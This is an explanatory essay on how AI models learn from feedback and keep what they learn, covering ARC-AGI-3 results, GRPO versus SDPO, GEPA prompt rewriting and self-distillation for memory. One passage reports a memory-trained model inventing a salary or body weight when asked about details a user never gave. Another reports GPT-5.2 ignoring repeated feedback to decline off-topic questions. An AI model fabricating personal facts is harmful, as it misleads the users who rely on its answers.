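The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits it to the harness. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and the harness lets the model do the same without giving it advice about the games. ARC Prize, however, wants to test every company's model under the same conditions, and it distrusts setups that researchers have built for particular games. In its early tests, one such setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's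 score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

Some of the early difficulty may have come from how the games were displayed. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games that keep as much of the original logic as possible but replace the grids with short strings of characters. People had needed far fewer steps than models in the original games, but they didn't have this advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the text versions. The same model had scored 0.4% on the official test in March, so it apparently could learn rules of this kind efficiently but struggled to see them in a grid. However, the text versions leave out some spatial puzzles, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

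Smaller models are still far behind. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the player infers a rule from several worked examples, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.8%. These models can often find a rule when given the evidence, but they fail when they have to collect the evidence themselves, discover the goal and keep track of both over many moves.

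A good procedure can also make up for some of this. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.6% on a public leaderboard using an openly available model on a single graphics processor. It tests its guesses with short series of moves and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It learns each new game only through these files and its current context, without any training on that game. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many choices, including earlier reinforcement learning.

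Matching human efficiency in actions is also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 per game at most.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the models had been trained on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models had been trained on material like its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. If developers have since trained their models on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, the models' prior knowledge may suit these games better than it suits an unfamiliar job. People who grew up with video games have a similar but smaller advantage.

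### How the human advantage divides

Prior knowledge accounts for the largest part of the human advantage in these games. Hiding visual cues worsened people's performance by a factor of 11, even though they kept many other expectations. The programs that needed close to the human number of actions also had strong priors. Researchers wrote EMPA's by hand, while the language models got theirs from training.

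Exploration matters too, but its contribution is hard to separate from that of prior knowledge, because a player needs some prior knowledge to decide what is worth trying. EMPA failed many games when it explored at random, even though its assumptions about objects hadn't changed. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13% to 95% with the same weights when it had to test its ideas systematically and plan with them. If people's advantage came mostly from learning more efficiently from each observation, these changes shouldn't have made so much difference.

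So the learning procedure explains less of the gap between people and machines than the thousandfold differences suggest, at least within a single game. A language model with a good prior, a sensible way of testing its ideas and a memory of its own reasoning can now learn an unfamiliar game in as few actions as a person. This is evidence against the strongest form of the algorithm view, that AI systems can't learn from little experience.

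EMPA and the language models kept what they learned about a game in explicit rules, notes or the current context. EfficientZero V2 stored what it learned in its weights, and it needed two hours of play and a lot of rehearsal for each game. DDQN also learned through its weights, without the rehearsal, and needed hundreds of hours. These results are therefore compatible with a narrower form of the algorithm view, in which models learn quickly within a session but are inefficient at making what they learn last. A test that lasts a few minutes can't show whether a player would still know the rules a month later.

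## What happens when a model is given richer feedback

Comparing people and programs on the same game keeps the feedback constant and changes the learner. Researchers have also done the reverse, keeping the model the same and improving the feedback. If models learn slowly mainly because their feedback is poor, the same model should learn much faster when it gets feedback on what it did wrong. Most of these experiments use programming, mathematics or puzzles, because a program can check the answers.

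### One score for every token

The usual baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard RLVR method, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes the token more or less likely:

**GRPO advantage = score of this attempt − average score of the group**

Suppose two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass their tests. GRPO subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score, so every token in the two successful programs gets +0.75 and every token in the six failures gets −0.25. A failed program may have 50 good lines and one wrong character, but GRPO penalizes all of it equally. The undeserved penalties on the good lines cancel out only over many attempts.

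### How SDPO scores each token separately

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposed a way to use the error message as well as the score. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model first attempts the problem. It then receives the question together with the feedback, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its attempt if it had seen the feedback first. This adds little computation because the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

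The researchers call the model without the feedback the student and the model with the feedback the self-teacher. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. Let *x* be the question, *f* the feedback, *s* the part of the attempt written so far, and π the model's probabilities for the next token. Then:

**SDPO loss = sum over all positions of KL( π(· | *x*, *s*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *s*) )**

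KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Training holds the self-teacher's side fixed, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. The resulting advantage differs from token to token:

**SDPO advantage = log [ π(token | *x*, *f*, *s*) ÷ π(token | *x*, *s*) ]**

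It is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely and negative for tokens that it makes less likely.

In the paper's example, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights is asked for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which is correct because Python's `range` stops just before its second number. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model recomputes the probabilities of its answer's tokens with this comment included, most barely change, because the function would begin the same way in either version. The probabilities change mainly where the code adds 1. In an illustration with invented numbers, the probability of the plus sign falls from 95% to 5%, so its advantage is log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9. The probability of a closing bracket in its place rises from 4% to 90%, so that token's advantage is about +3.1.

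The model located the mistake through in-context learning, without being shown the corrected code, and training can then store the correction in the weights. An editor's comment, "you start with the question," could similarly change the probabilities for the opening of a clip and leave the rest unchanged.

### What the richer feedback added

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest-style programming problems. The 8-billion-weight model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Its lead grew with model size and was small for the smallest models. In an older Qwen family, a model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. This may be because a model that misreads an error message trains itself on the misreading.

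SDPO differs from GRPO in both the feedback it uses and how finely it assigns credit, so the researchers tested the two differences separately. They averaged all of SDPO's token advantages into a single number per attempt, which made its credit assignment as coarse as GRPO's. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than full SDPO did. They also varied the self-teacher's input. After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9% when the self-teacher received only error messages, 42.6% when it received only the model's own successful attempts at the same problem, and 48.3% when it received both.

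Written feedback can also help before the model has any successes to reinforce. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO separately to each of nine problems that the model almost never solved. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of cases, compared with 42% for independent attempts and 36% for one long conversation that included the feedback. It solved one problem that neither alternative solved, after 321 attempts. GRPO would have learned nothing from the failures before the first solution, because they all had the same score.

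Part of SDPO's advantage doesn't depend on richer feedback. In tests on science questions and software tools, the models got only right-or-wrong scores. SDPO used a model's own successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones, so it worked from the same kind of attempts and scores as GRPO. SDPO averaged 70.2% after training, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. It led by more than 20 points in chemistry for one model but trailed slightly in biology for both. On average, SDPO still got more out of the same feedback, as the algorithm view would predict.

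### Testing on new problems

The programming result has a serious weakness. SDPO had trained on the same 131 problems that it was later tested on, with half of each problem's test cases held back. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment in October with separate problems for training and testing. After 200 steps, the scores on unseen problems had changed as follows:

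| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 23 points on the problems it had trained on. It was ahead of GRPO on those problems after 80 steps, where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. SDPO had mostly learned those particular problems. An assistant who learned this way could fix one clip perfectly without getting any better at fixing new ones.

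The science results hold up better, because those tests used new questions from the same subject. Adhinarta and colleagues confirmed that SDPO improved faster at first in biology, chemistry and physics. But after 200 steps, the two methods' average scores across all five domains were about even, at 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. Training on one science subject with SDPO also lowered accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points on average, while GRPO slightly raised it. Early speed matters more than the final score at work, where feedback is scarce, but a model that got worse at other tasks as it learned one would be little use.

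The loss may come from how SDPO changes the model's reasoning. Hübotter and colleagues had praised SDPO's short answers. On one chemistry question, GRPO produced a wrong answer of 5,549 tokens that contained the word "Wait" 25 times, while SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens. But a model trained to express less doubt may also catch fewer of its own mistakes. The self-teacher has seen the solution, so it doesn't need to express doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the student copies this confidence and then serves as an even more confident teacher.

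Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a related method that shows the teacher a written solution to each mathematics problem. The teacher could reason at length before answering, while the student had to answer directly. Training raised the 8-billion-weight student's score from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution, to 33.2% when it saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when it saw no solution. The student had learned to reason at length, and the richer feedback had contributed nothing. These tests cover two methods and models of up to 14 billion weights, so they don't rule out better results from newer methods or larger models.

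### Why copying a better teacher can backfire

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad had already proved in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (June 2026) that an SDPO-style update can make a student worse even when its teacher is better. Their argument uses three possible answers worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The probabilities below are invented, and the last two columns show the result of one small, idealized training step.

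| Answer | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-style step | Student after a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1 point) | 10% | 60% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Mediocre (0.5 points) | 50% | 1% | 48.9% | 49.5% |
| Bad (0 points) | 40% | 39% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| Average points | 0.350 | 0.605 | 0.348 | 0.353 |

SDPO's update depends on the ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each answer. The student is 50 times as likely as the teacher to give the mediocre answer, so the update quickly moves probability away from it. Much of that probability goes to the bad answer, which the student was already more likely to give than the excellent one. The average score falls, even though the teacher gives the bad answer slightly less often than the student does.

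The researchers' own method, DistIL, moves the student directly towards the teacher's probabilities. It adapts DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which an expert advises on the situations the learner gets into. DistIL also passes disagreements at later tokens back to the earlier choices that led to them. SDPO doesn't do this, so it can miss an early decision that causes trouble only much later.

In the DistIL paper's tests with the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, DistIL averaged 76.1% on science questions, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, but this comparison followed SDPO's original set-up and so probably has the same weakness. All three methods received the same feedback in the science tests, so the differences there are a little more evidence for the algorithm view.

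### Learning from written criticism

Error messages are a narrow kind of feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used written criticism, which is closer to what an editor provides. A Llama model with 8 billion weights attempted a task, a much larger model criticized the attempt, and the Llama model tried again. The researchers then tested the Llama model on its first attempts, without criticism.

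They compared two ways of training on the criticism. In self-distillation, the model learns to answer the original question with its improved second attempt. In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict what the critic will write.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, scores only | GRPO, with criticism and a second attempt | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
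| Working out who is lying | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Adding criticism to ordinary GRPO helped only with the matrix puzzles. In the other tasks, the model learned to revise its work after criticism but hardly improved its first attempts. With the same model and the same kind of criticism, the two new procedures more than doubled the score on two of the puzzles, so the learning procedure was the bottleneck for those tasks.

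A training procedure can easily waste good feedback. Suppose a quarter of first attempts succeed, and every second attempt succeeds after criticism. If training compares each second attempt with the average second attempt, the difference is always zero and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead compare second attempts with the average *first* attempt, so each successful revision gets a training signal of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

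They also varied the feedback while keeping the self-distillation procedure. When they replaced the criticism with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, the model learned much less. This is close to an ideal test of the view that weak feedback limits learning, and the result supports that view. So the model needed both informative criticism and a procedure that could store it to learn the puzzles. However, the gains in mathematics were only a few points. The critic was also a larger model, with 235 billion weights, so some of the improvement may have come from its knowledge of how to solve the puzzles. Learning from a more knowledgeable critic isn't unrealistic, since an editor also knows more than a new assistant, but it makes the source of the gain harder to identify.

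Developers have begun to use this approach in products. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly on short written hints placed at the point where the model could have done better. The company says credit assignment is getting harder because an attempt can now be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

### Rewriting the instructions

A model can also learn from feedback by having its instructions rewritten, without any change to its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) automates this. It runs the model on a few tasks and collects its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors or failed requirements. A language model uses this record to diagnose what went wrong and propose new instructions. If these do better on the same few tasks, GEPA adds them to a pool and tests them on a larger set. Later revisions start from any instructions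 that are the best so far on at least one task, because the search tends to get stuck if it always revises the instructions with the best overall score.

Some of the lessons resemble advice a colleague might give. Under GEPA's instructions for questions that need several documents, the model should not repeat the original question in its second search. If the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

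| Task (8-billion-weight Qwen model) | Before | GRPO, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against several documents | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without revealing private details | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
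| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average while using as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. Most of GEPA's attempts only tested whether new instructions were better. It learned from only 79 to 737 attempts, and on one task it matched GRPO's best validation score after learning from six. The instructions GEPA wrote for the Qwen model also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, so the lessons were mostly about the tasks rather than Qwen's quirks.

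GEPA did worse than GRPO on competition mathematics, perhaps because mathematical skill is hard to put into a few paragraphs of advice. Song and colleagues found a sharper contrast between tasks when they tested another method that improves text instead of weights. It scored 5.5% on the puzzle about liars, no better than the untrained model, but 8.25 out of 10 on a creative-writing test, close to self-distillation's 8.80. Cutting clips to an editor's taste is probably more like the writing test than the puzzle.

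GEPA uses more feedback than GRPO and also learns from it differently, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The comparison does show that an existing model can make a lasting improvement from a few hundred examples or fewer when the lesson can be put into words.

### When good feedback isn't enough

Models sometimes fail to use even excellent feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, a second model explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer. This second model was given the correct answer and, in some tasks, the full solution. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several from Meta's Llama family.

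Better feedback helped a great deal. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But improvement usually slowed after two to four rounds of feedback. On AIME, even the best models scored 15 to 25 points lower than they would have if they had corrected every mistake that the feedback explained properly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was only 3 to 8 points. Depending on the task, the researchers attributed 63% to 100% of the errors that the two versions of Claude still made after ten rounds to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

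Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of this resistance and didn't find one. Models didn't resist feedback more when they were more confident, when the facts were more familiar or when the problem needed more steps, and different models kept failing on different questions. Blocking answers that a model had already tried helped somewhat. Some "feedback resistance" may also be a lack of skill, since a model can identify the wrong step and still be unable to correct it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 100% figure there covers only a few errors.

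Later work with newer models suggests that the quality of the feedback and the model's use of it both still matter. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 16 models on tasks with several attempts. In one set of tasks, a marking guide listed the requirements for a good answer. The researchers measured how many of the requirements a model missed at first were met in its best later attempt.

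| What the model received before trying again | Missed requirements it later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.5% |
| Only the news that it had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model that hadn't seen the marking guide | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model that had seen it | 73.8% |

This strongly supports the feedback view, at least within a session. Criticism helped only when the critic knew what a good answer required, in which case it doubled the number of repairs. New assistants are in much the same position, because they can't guess all of an editor's unwritten requirements.

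In programming, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 to 26 points when told only that its code had failed, because it could work out the reason itself. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained almost nothing from the same feedback, and Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions. How much feedback helps therefore depends heavily on the model.

Yen and colleagues examined 842 revisions across four sets of tasks and found that 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some and 22% with none. In one task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to advise on side jobs and decline unrelated questions, but it answered a user who asked whether AI makes painting pointless. After feedback that it should have declined, it still answered the question in every revision and changed only which painting job it recommended. Some revisions that dealt with all of the feedback still failed because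 they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

Feedback can even make small models more likely to repeat a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models wrote a failed software command 19% of the time after seeing it fail, though they had never written that exact command before the failure. This happened mainly because the models tended to copy the command from the transcript, and the error message did little to prevent it.

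Weaker models also have more to gain, because they detect fewer of their own mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

A model can fail to interpret feedback during training too. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) tested SDPO with one attempt per problem, so the model rarely had a successful attempt to compare with a failed one. The model got worse when it learned only from raw error messages. When it first wrote down what had caused the failure and what to do about it, it did better than the standard version with eight attempts. An error message usually shows that something broke, but not which decision broke it. Here the model could supply that explanation itself, which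 suggests that some feedback is poor only because training uses it before it has been interpreted.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that models trained to follow criticism may also follow criticism that is wrong. An assistant therefore needs to recognize mistaken feedback, such as when the editor has misremembered the interview.

### At an editor's pace

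SDPO's original programming run used about 20,000 attempts, or roughly 150 per problem. An editor who comments on five drafts a day would need 16 years to comment on that many. SDPO matched GRPO with a quarter of the attempts, which would still take the editor four years. GEPA's 79 to 737 learning attempts would take between three weeks and seven months, which is within the range of a human apprenticeship. But to choose between instructions, GEPA also needed thousands of automatically scored attempts, which is more than any editor would score.

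Better feedback and better ways of using it have so far reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 4 to 35. The human advantage was roughly a thousandfold in the Atari comparison with DDQN, and Patel's lowest figure for language is 50,000-fold. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the Atari program started with random weights and Patel's figure covers all of a model's training. The feedback experiments also didn't look for the smallest number of corrections needed. Even so, nothing in their results suggests that richer feedback alone would let a model trained with today's methods learn a job from a few comments.

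The tasks are also far from real jobs. Nearly all are short and have answers that a program or another model can mark, and the model being trained can repeat each task as often as the researchers like. The gains become less reliable when the work involves many steps. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026), models that searched for information over several rounds often did better with feedback in the prompt. Training meant to make them search equally well without the feedback helped briefly, but their performance then fell back.

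## How a lesson from one session can be made to last

If an editor's comment leads a model to recut a clip well, but the model repeats the mistake in a new session, the comment contained enough information, at least for that clip. Clearer feedback wouldn't have helped, because the model extracted the information but didn't keep it, which supports the algorithm view.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can gain within a session. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights picked the right software tool for 42% of requests. When it could also see an expert's response to each request, it was right every time. The researchers read its reasoning in 50 cases and found it sound in all of them, so the model wasn't just copying. But its weights hadn't changed, so without the expert's response it would fall back to 42%.

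### Why in-context learning is fast but needs so much memory

Nearly all language models are transformers. As a transformer reads a token, each layer computes a *key*, which later tokens can match against, and a *value*, which holds the information to pass on if they match. The model keeps both in its KV cache, the working memory for the session. An editor's comment is therefore available in full as soon as the model has read it. The weights don't have to change, because pretraining has already taught the model how to use text it can look up.

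Training stores a lesson in weights that the model also uses for everything else. Each adjustment must be small to avoid damaging other skills, so the model usually learns only a little from a single example.

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel compares how much storage Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses per token in its cache and in its weights. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes with every token the model reads. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 0.075 bits of weights per training token. The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token.

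This ratio compares storage and is a poor measure of knowledge gained. Identifying a token in a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only 17 bits, but the cache uses 2.6 million bits per token, all of which the model could recompute from the text and its weights. The figure for the weights also depends on how much text Meta chose to train on. With a tenth of the text, the same model would have had 0.75 bits of weights per token, but it would probably have known less.

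The cache still takes a lot of memory. After about 430,000 tokens, Llama's is as large as the model's weights. Patel puts an hour of video at around a million tokens, which would need about 330 gigabytes at this rate. Newer designs compress the cache or skip parts of it, and Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle to learning on the job.

### The same facts in context and in the weights

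In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can do as much with a fact in its weights as with the same fact in its context. They made up facts that couldn't have appeared in the model's pretraining data, then either put them in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them.

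One test used sentences about fictional celebrities that gave the name first, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The researchers then gave the model the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly always right when the sentences were in its prompt, but almost never right after it was fine-tuned on them.

The difference was smaller for a set of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects. Here fine-tuning beat chance even on reversed facts, perhaps because the model could work out the answer from related facts. Putting the articles in context hardly helped when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact about it.

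Poor feedback can't explain these gaps, because both versions of the model received the same facts. But closing them didn't require a new learning algorithm. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase the facts, reverse them and work out their implications while they were in its context. After being fine-tuned on both the facts and this extra text, the model often did better than it had with the facts in its prompt. An assistant might similarly spend an evening thinking about what the editor's comment means for other kinds of interview.

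Lessons stored in the weights may also generalize differently from lessons in the context. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that models tended to compare new cases with the examples in their context, but to apply simpler rules when they had learned from training. Patel similarly thinks people benefit from having to compress their experience. He mentions people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

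### What notes can preserve

Developers have four main ways to carry a lesson beyond the session:

| Method | What goes in | What changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | The model's summary of what it learned | A text file | The note leaves out something important, or the model applies it in the wrong place |
| Fine-tuning on the transcript | Every token of the session | The weights | The model learns the wording instead of the lesson and forgets older skills |
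| Self-distillation | The model's own attempts, judged by a copy that has seen the lesson | The weights, or a small set of extra ones | The model copies the copy's mistakes, and older lessons fade |
| Self-built practice environments | Scored attempts at tasks the model wrote | The weights | The model learns things that are true only in the simulation |

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a note system on 97 tasks, each a simulated conversation with a bank customer. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the system. In every version of the test, the model, Mistral Large, could search the roughly 700 documents that contained the bank's rules. It attempted each task four times. After each attempt it could save a note with a rule for what to do in a particular situation, then look up these notes in later attempts.

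When the model was told only whether it had succeeded, its notes raised its success rate to 1.6 times the rate without notes. After it succeeded at a task once, its next attempt at that task succeeded 88% of the time. When the model also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the rate without notes, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without them. With corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

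These gains reflect memory more than judgement. The model met the same 97 tasks each time and saw the solution to each task it failed, whereas an editor wouldn't send out the same interview repeatedly. The notes did help other models, however. Mistral's success rate rose by 22 points when it read Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points when it read Mistral's. A company could therefore keep its notes when it switches to another model, which it can't easily do with changes to the weights.

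*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a test with 120 series of five assignments from 89 professional roles. Each step in a series is a new assignment. One series begins with a comparison of two versions of a processor design and ends with a report for customers on faults in chips already sold. Each system's weights stay frozen, but it can keep notes and reusable procedures.

The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. When systems were told which category of requirement they had failed and could revise once, the pass rate rose by a median of 5.3 points. Under the strict scoring, one missed requirement fails an assignment, and a final failure also forfeits the rest of the series. The pass rate depends on both skill at the work and the ability to learn from it, so it doesn't measure how much the notes contributed.

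### Whether long contexts and good notes are enough

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that written notes will be enough for most practical purposes. It proposes that a model keep short memories permanently in its context and write longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of them. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of memories each, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, a new model might be available to compress the old memories. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year.

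An editor's comments take up very little room. At 100 tokens a day, the spare half would hold nearly 14 years of them. The clips need far more space, but a comment such as "do it like Tuesday's" is useless without them.

The essay argues that today's notes work poorly because of the models that write and read them. To write a useful note, a model must identify what it learned in this session that a new session will lack. The model that reads the note later must also recognise when the note is irrelevant. The writer found that Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

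Developers could train models to write notes that are more useful in later sessions. After finishing a task, a model would write notes, then use them in new sessions on both similar and dissimilar tasks. Training would reward the model according to how well those sessions went and penalize it for long notes. The proposal is still a sketch, without experiments to support it.

Notes can also lose information each time a model shortens them. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which summarizing a long context lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped some instructions.

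Patel's main objection is that notes can't pass on a skill, which he illustrated with the saxophone students. He also thinks developers waste what their models learn in use if none of it gets back into the weights. The essay partly concedes this, since it expects notes to supply information but greater intelligence to come only from new models. It replies that new models arrive every few months, and that private changes to the weights would have to be made again for each one.

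The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of a job consists of information. A note can include "Don't open on the host's question," but it may not be able to convey a feel for how long a pause should last. The experiments with rewritten instructions also suggest that tasks differ. Better instructions helped a great deal with searching documents, but on competition mathematics they helped less than training did.

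### Training on what happened

The simplest way to put a session into the weights is to fine-tune the model to predict the transcript. Patel thinks this is the wrong target, because people don't get better at a job by memorizing everything that happened each day.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested something similar by comparing several ways of teaching a model facts from Wikipedia articles about 2025 natural disasters, which were too recent for it to know about. Some test questions were directly about a fact, while others depended on it indirectly, such as which countries had needed international aid that year.

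| How the model learned the facts | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. Fine-tuning a reasoning model called Olmo on medical answers that included no reasoning lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5%, apparently because it learned to imitate the short answers and think less. Self-distillation on the same answers raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

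### Distilling a session into the weights

SDPO, which trains a model on its error messages, is one form of self-distillation. Self-distillation can store any lesson that the model can use in context in the model's weights. A copy of the model with the lesson in its context scores each token of the model's own attempt, and training moves the model towards those scores.

The method is called on-policy because the model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes. The method needs no score. But once an attempt has gone wrong, the copy is judging the rest of an approach it would never have taken. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the copy rewrites the attempt from the first error onwards.

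Self-distillation should also cause less forgetting, because the copy is the same model and mostly writes what the model would have written anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues found that seeing an expert's response changed the model's probabilities about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. They then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its earlier skills declined as soon as it started learning a new one.

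Self-distillation's results depend on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. It also took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. The models sometimes copied habits that no longer made sense, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

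Other versions of self-distillation cause more forgetting. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO training on one science subject made models worse in other domains. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) points out that the copy is shown correct answers in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, but error messages in SDPO. A good result for one method therefore needn't hold for another.

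### How long a distilled lesson lasts

*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracked memories over a much longer period. The researchers used the conversation histories of eight users, each with more than 100 sessions, and trained a separate small set of extra weights for each user. After every session, the model trained on 1,800 of its own answers. The researchers asked 1,438 questions, each right after the session that made it answerable.

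| How a model with 9 billion weights remembered the user | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% |
| Looking up the five most relevant notes | 47.8% |
| As many notes as possible in the context | 51.9% |
| Self-distillation | 59.9% |
| Self-distillation, with each answer checked against notes | 66.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning used the same training data as self-distillation, so the 23-point difference between them came from the training procedure. But the new memories faded, and on questions repeated 80 sessions later, self-distillation scored 32.4% while looking up notes still scored 40.1%. Looking up notes had begun to score higher after about 20 sessions. With a larger model of 27 billion weights, self-distillation's initial lead over the best text-based method was also only 1.2 points.

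The model also had no way to check from its weights whether it had ever learned something. When asked about details a user had never mentioned, it sometimes invented a salary or a body weight. It could decline such questions only because its training included some unanswerable ones. When Fang and colleagues removed these from the training data, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88% to 1%.

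When the newly trained model became the teacher for the next session, mistaken lessons also accumulated until its memory collapsed. Using the original model as the teacher every time, with recent notes in its context, raised accuracy by about 14 points over the whole series of sessions. Practising old answers to prevent forgetting taught the model facts that had since changed. For example, if an editor stops wanting music in March, practising February's answers would teach the model to add it again.

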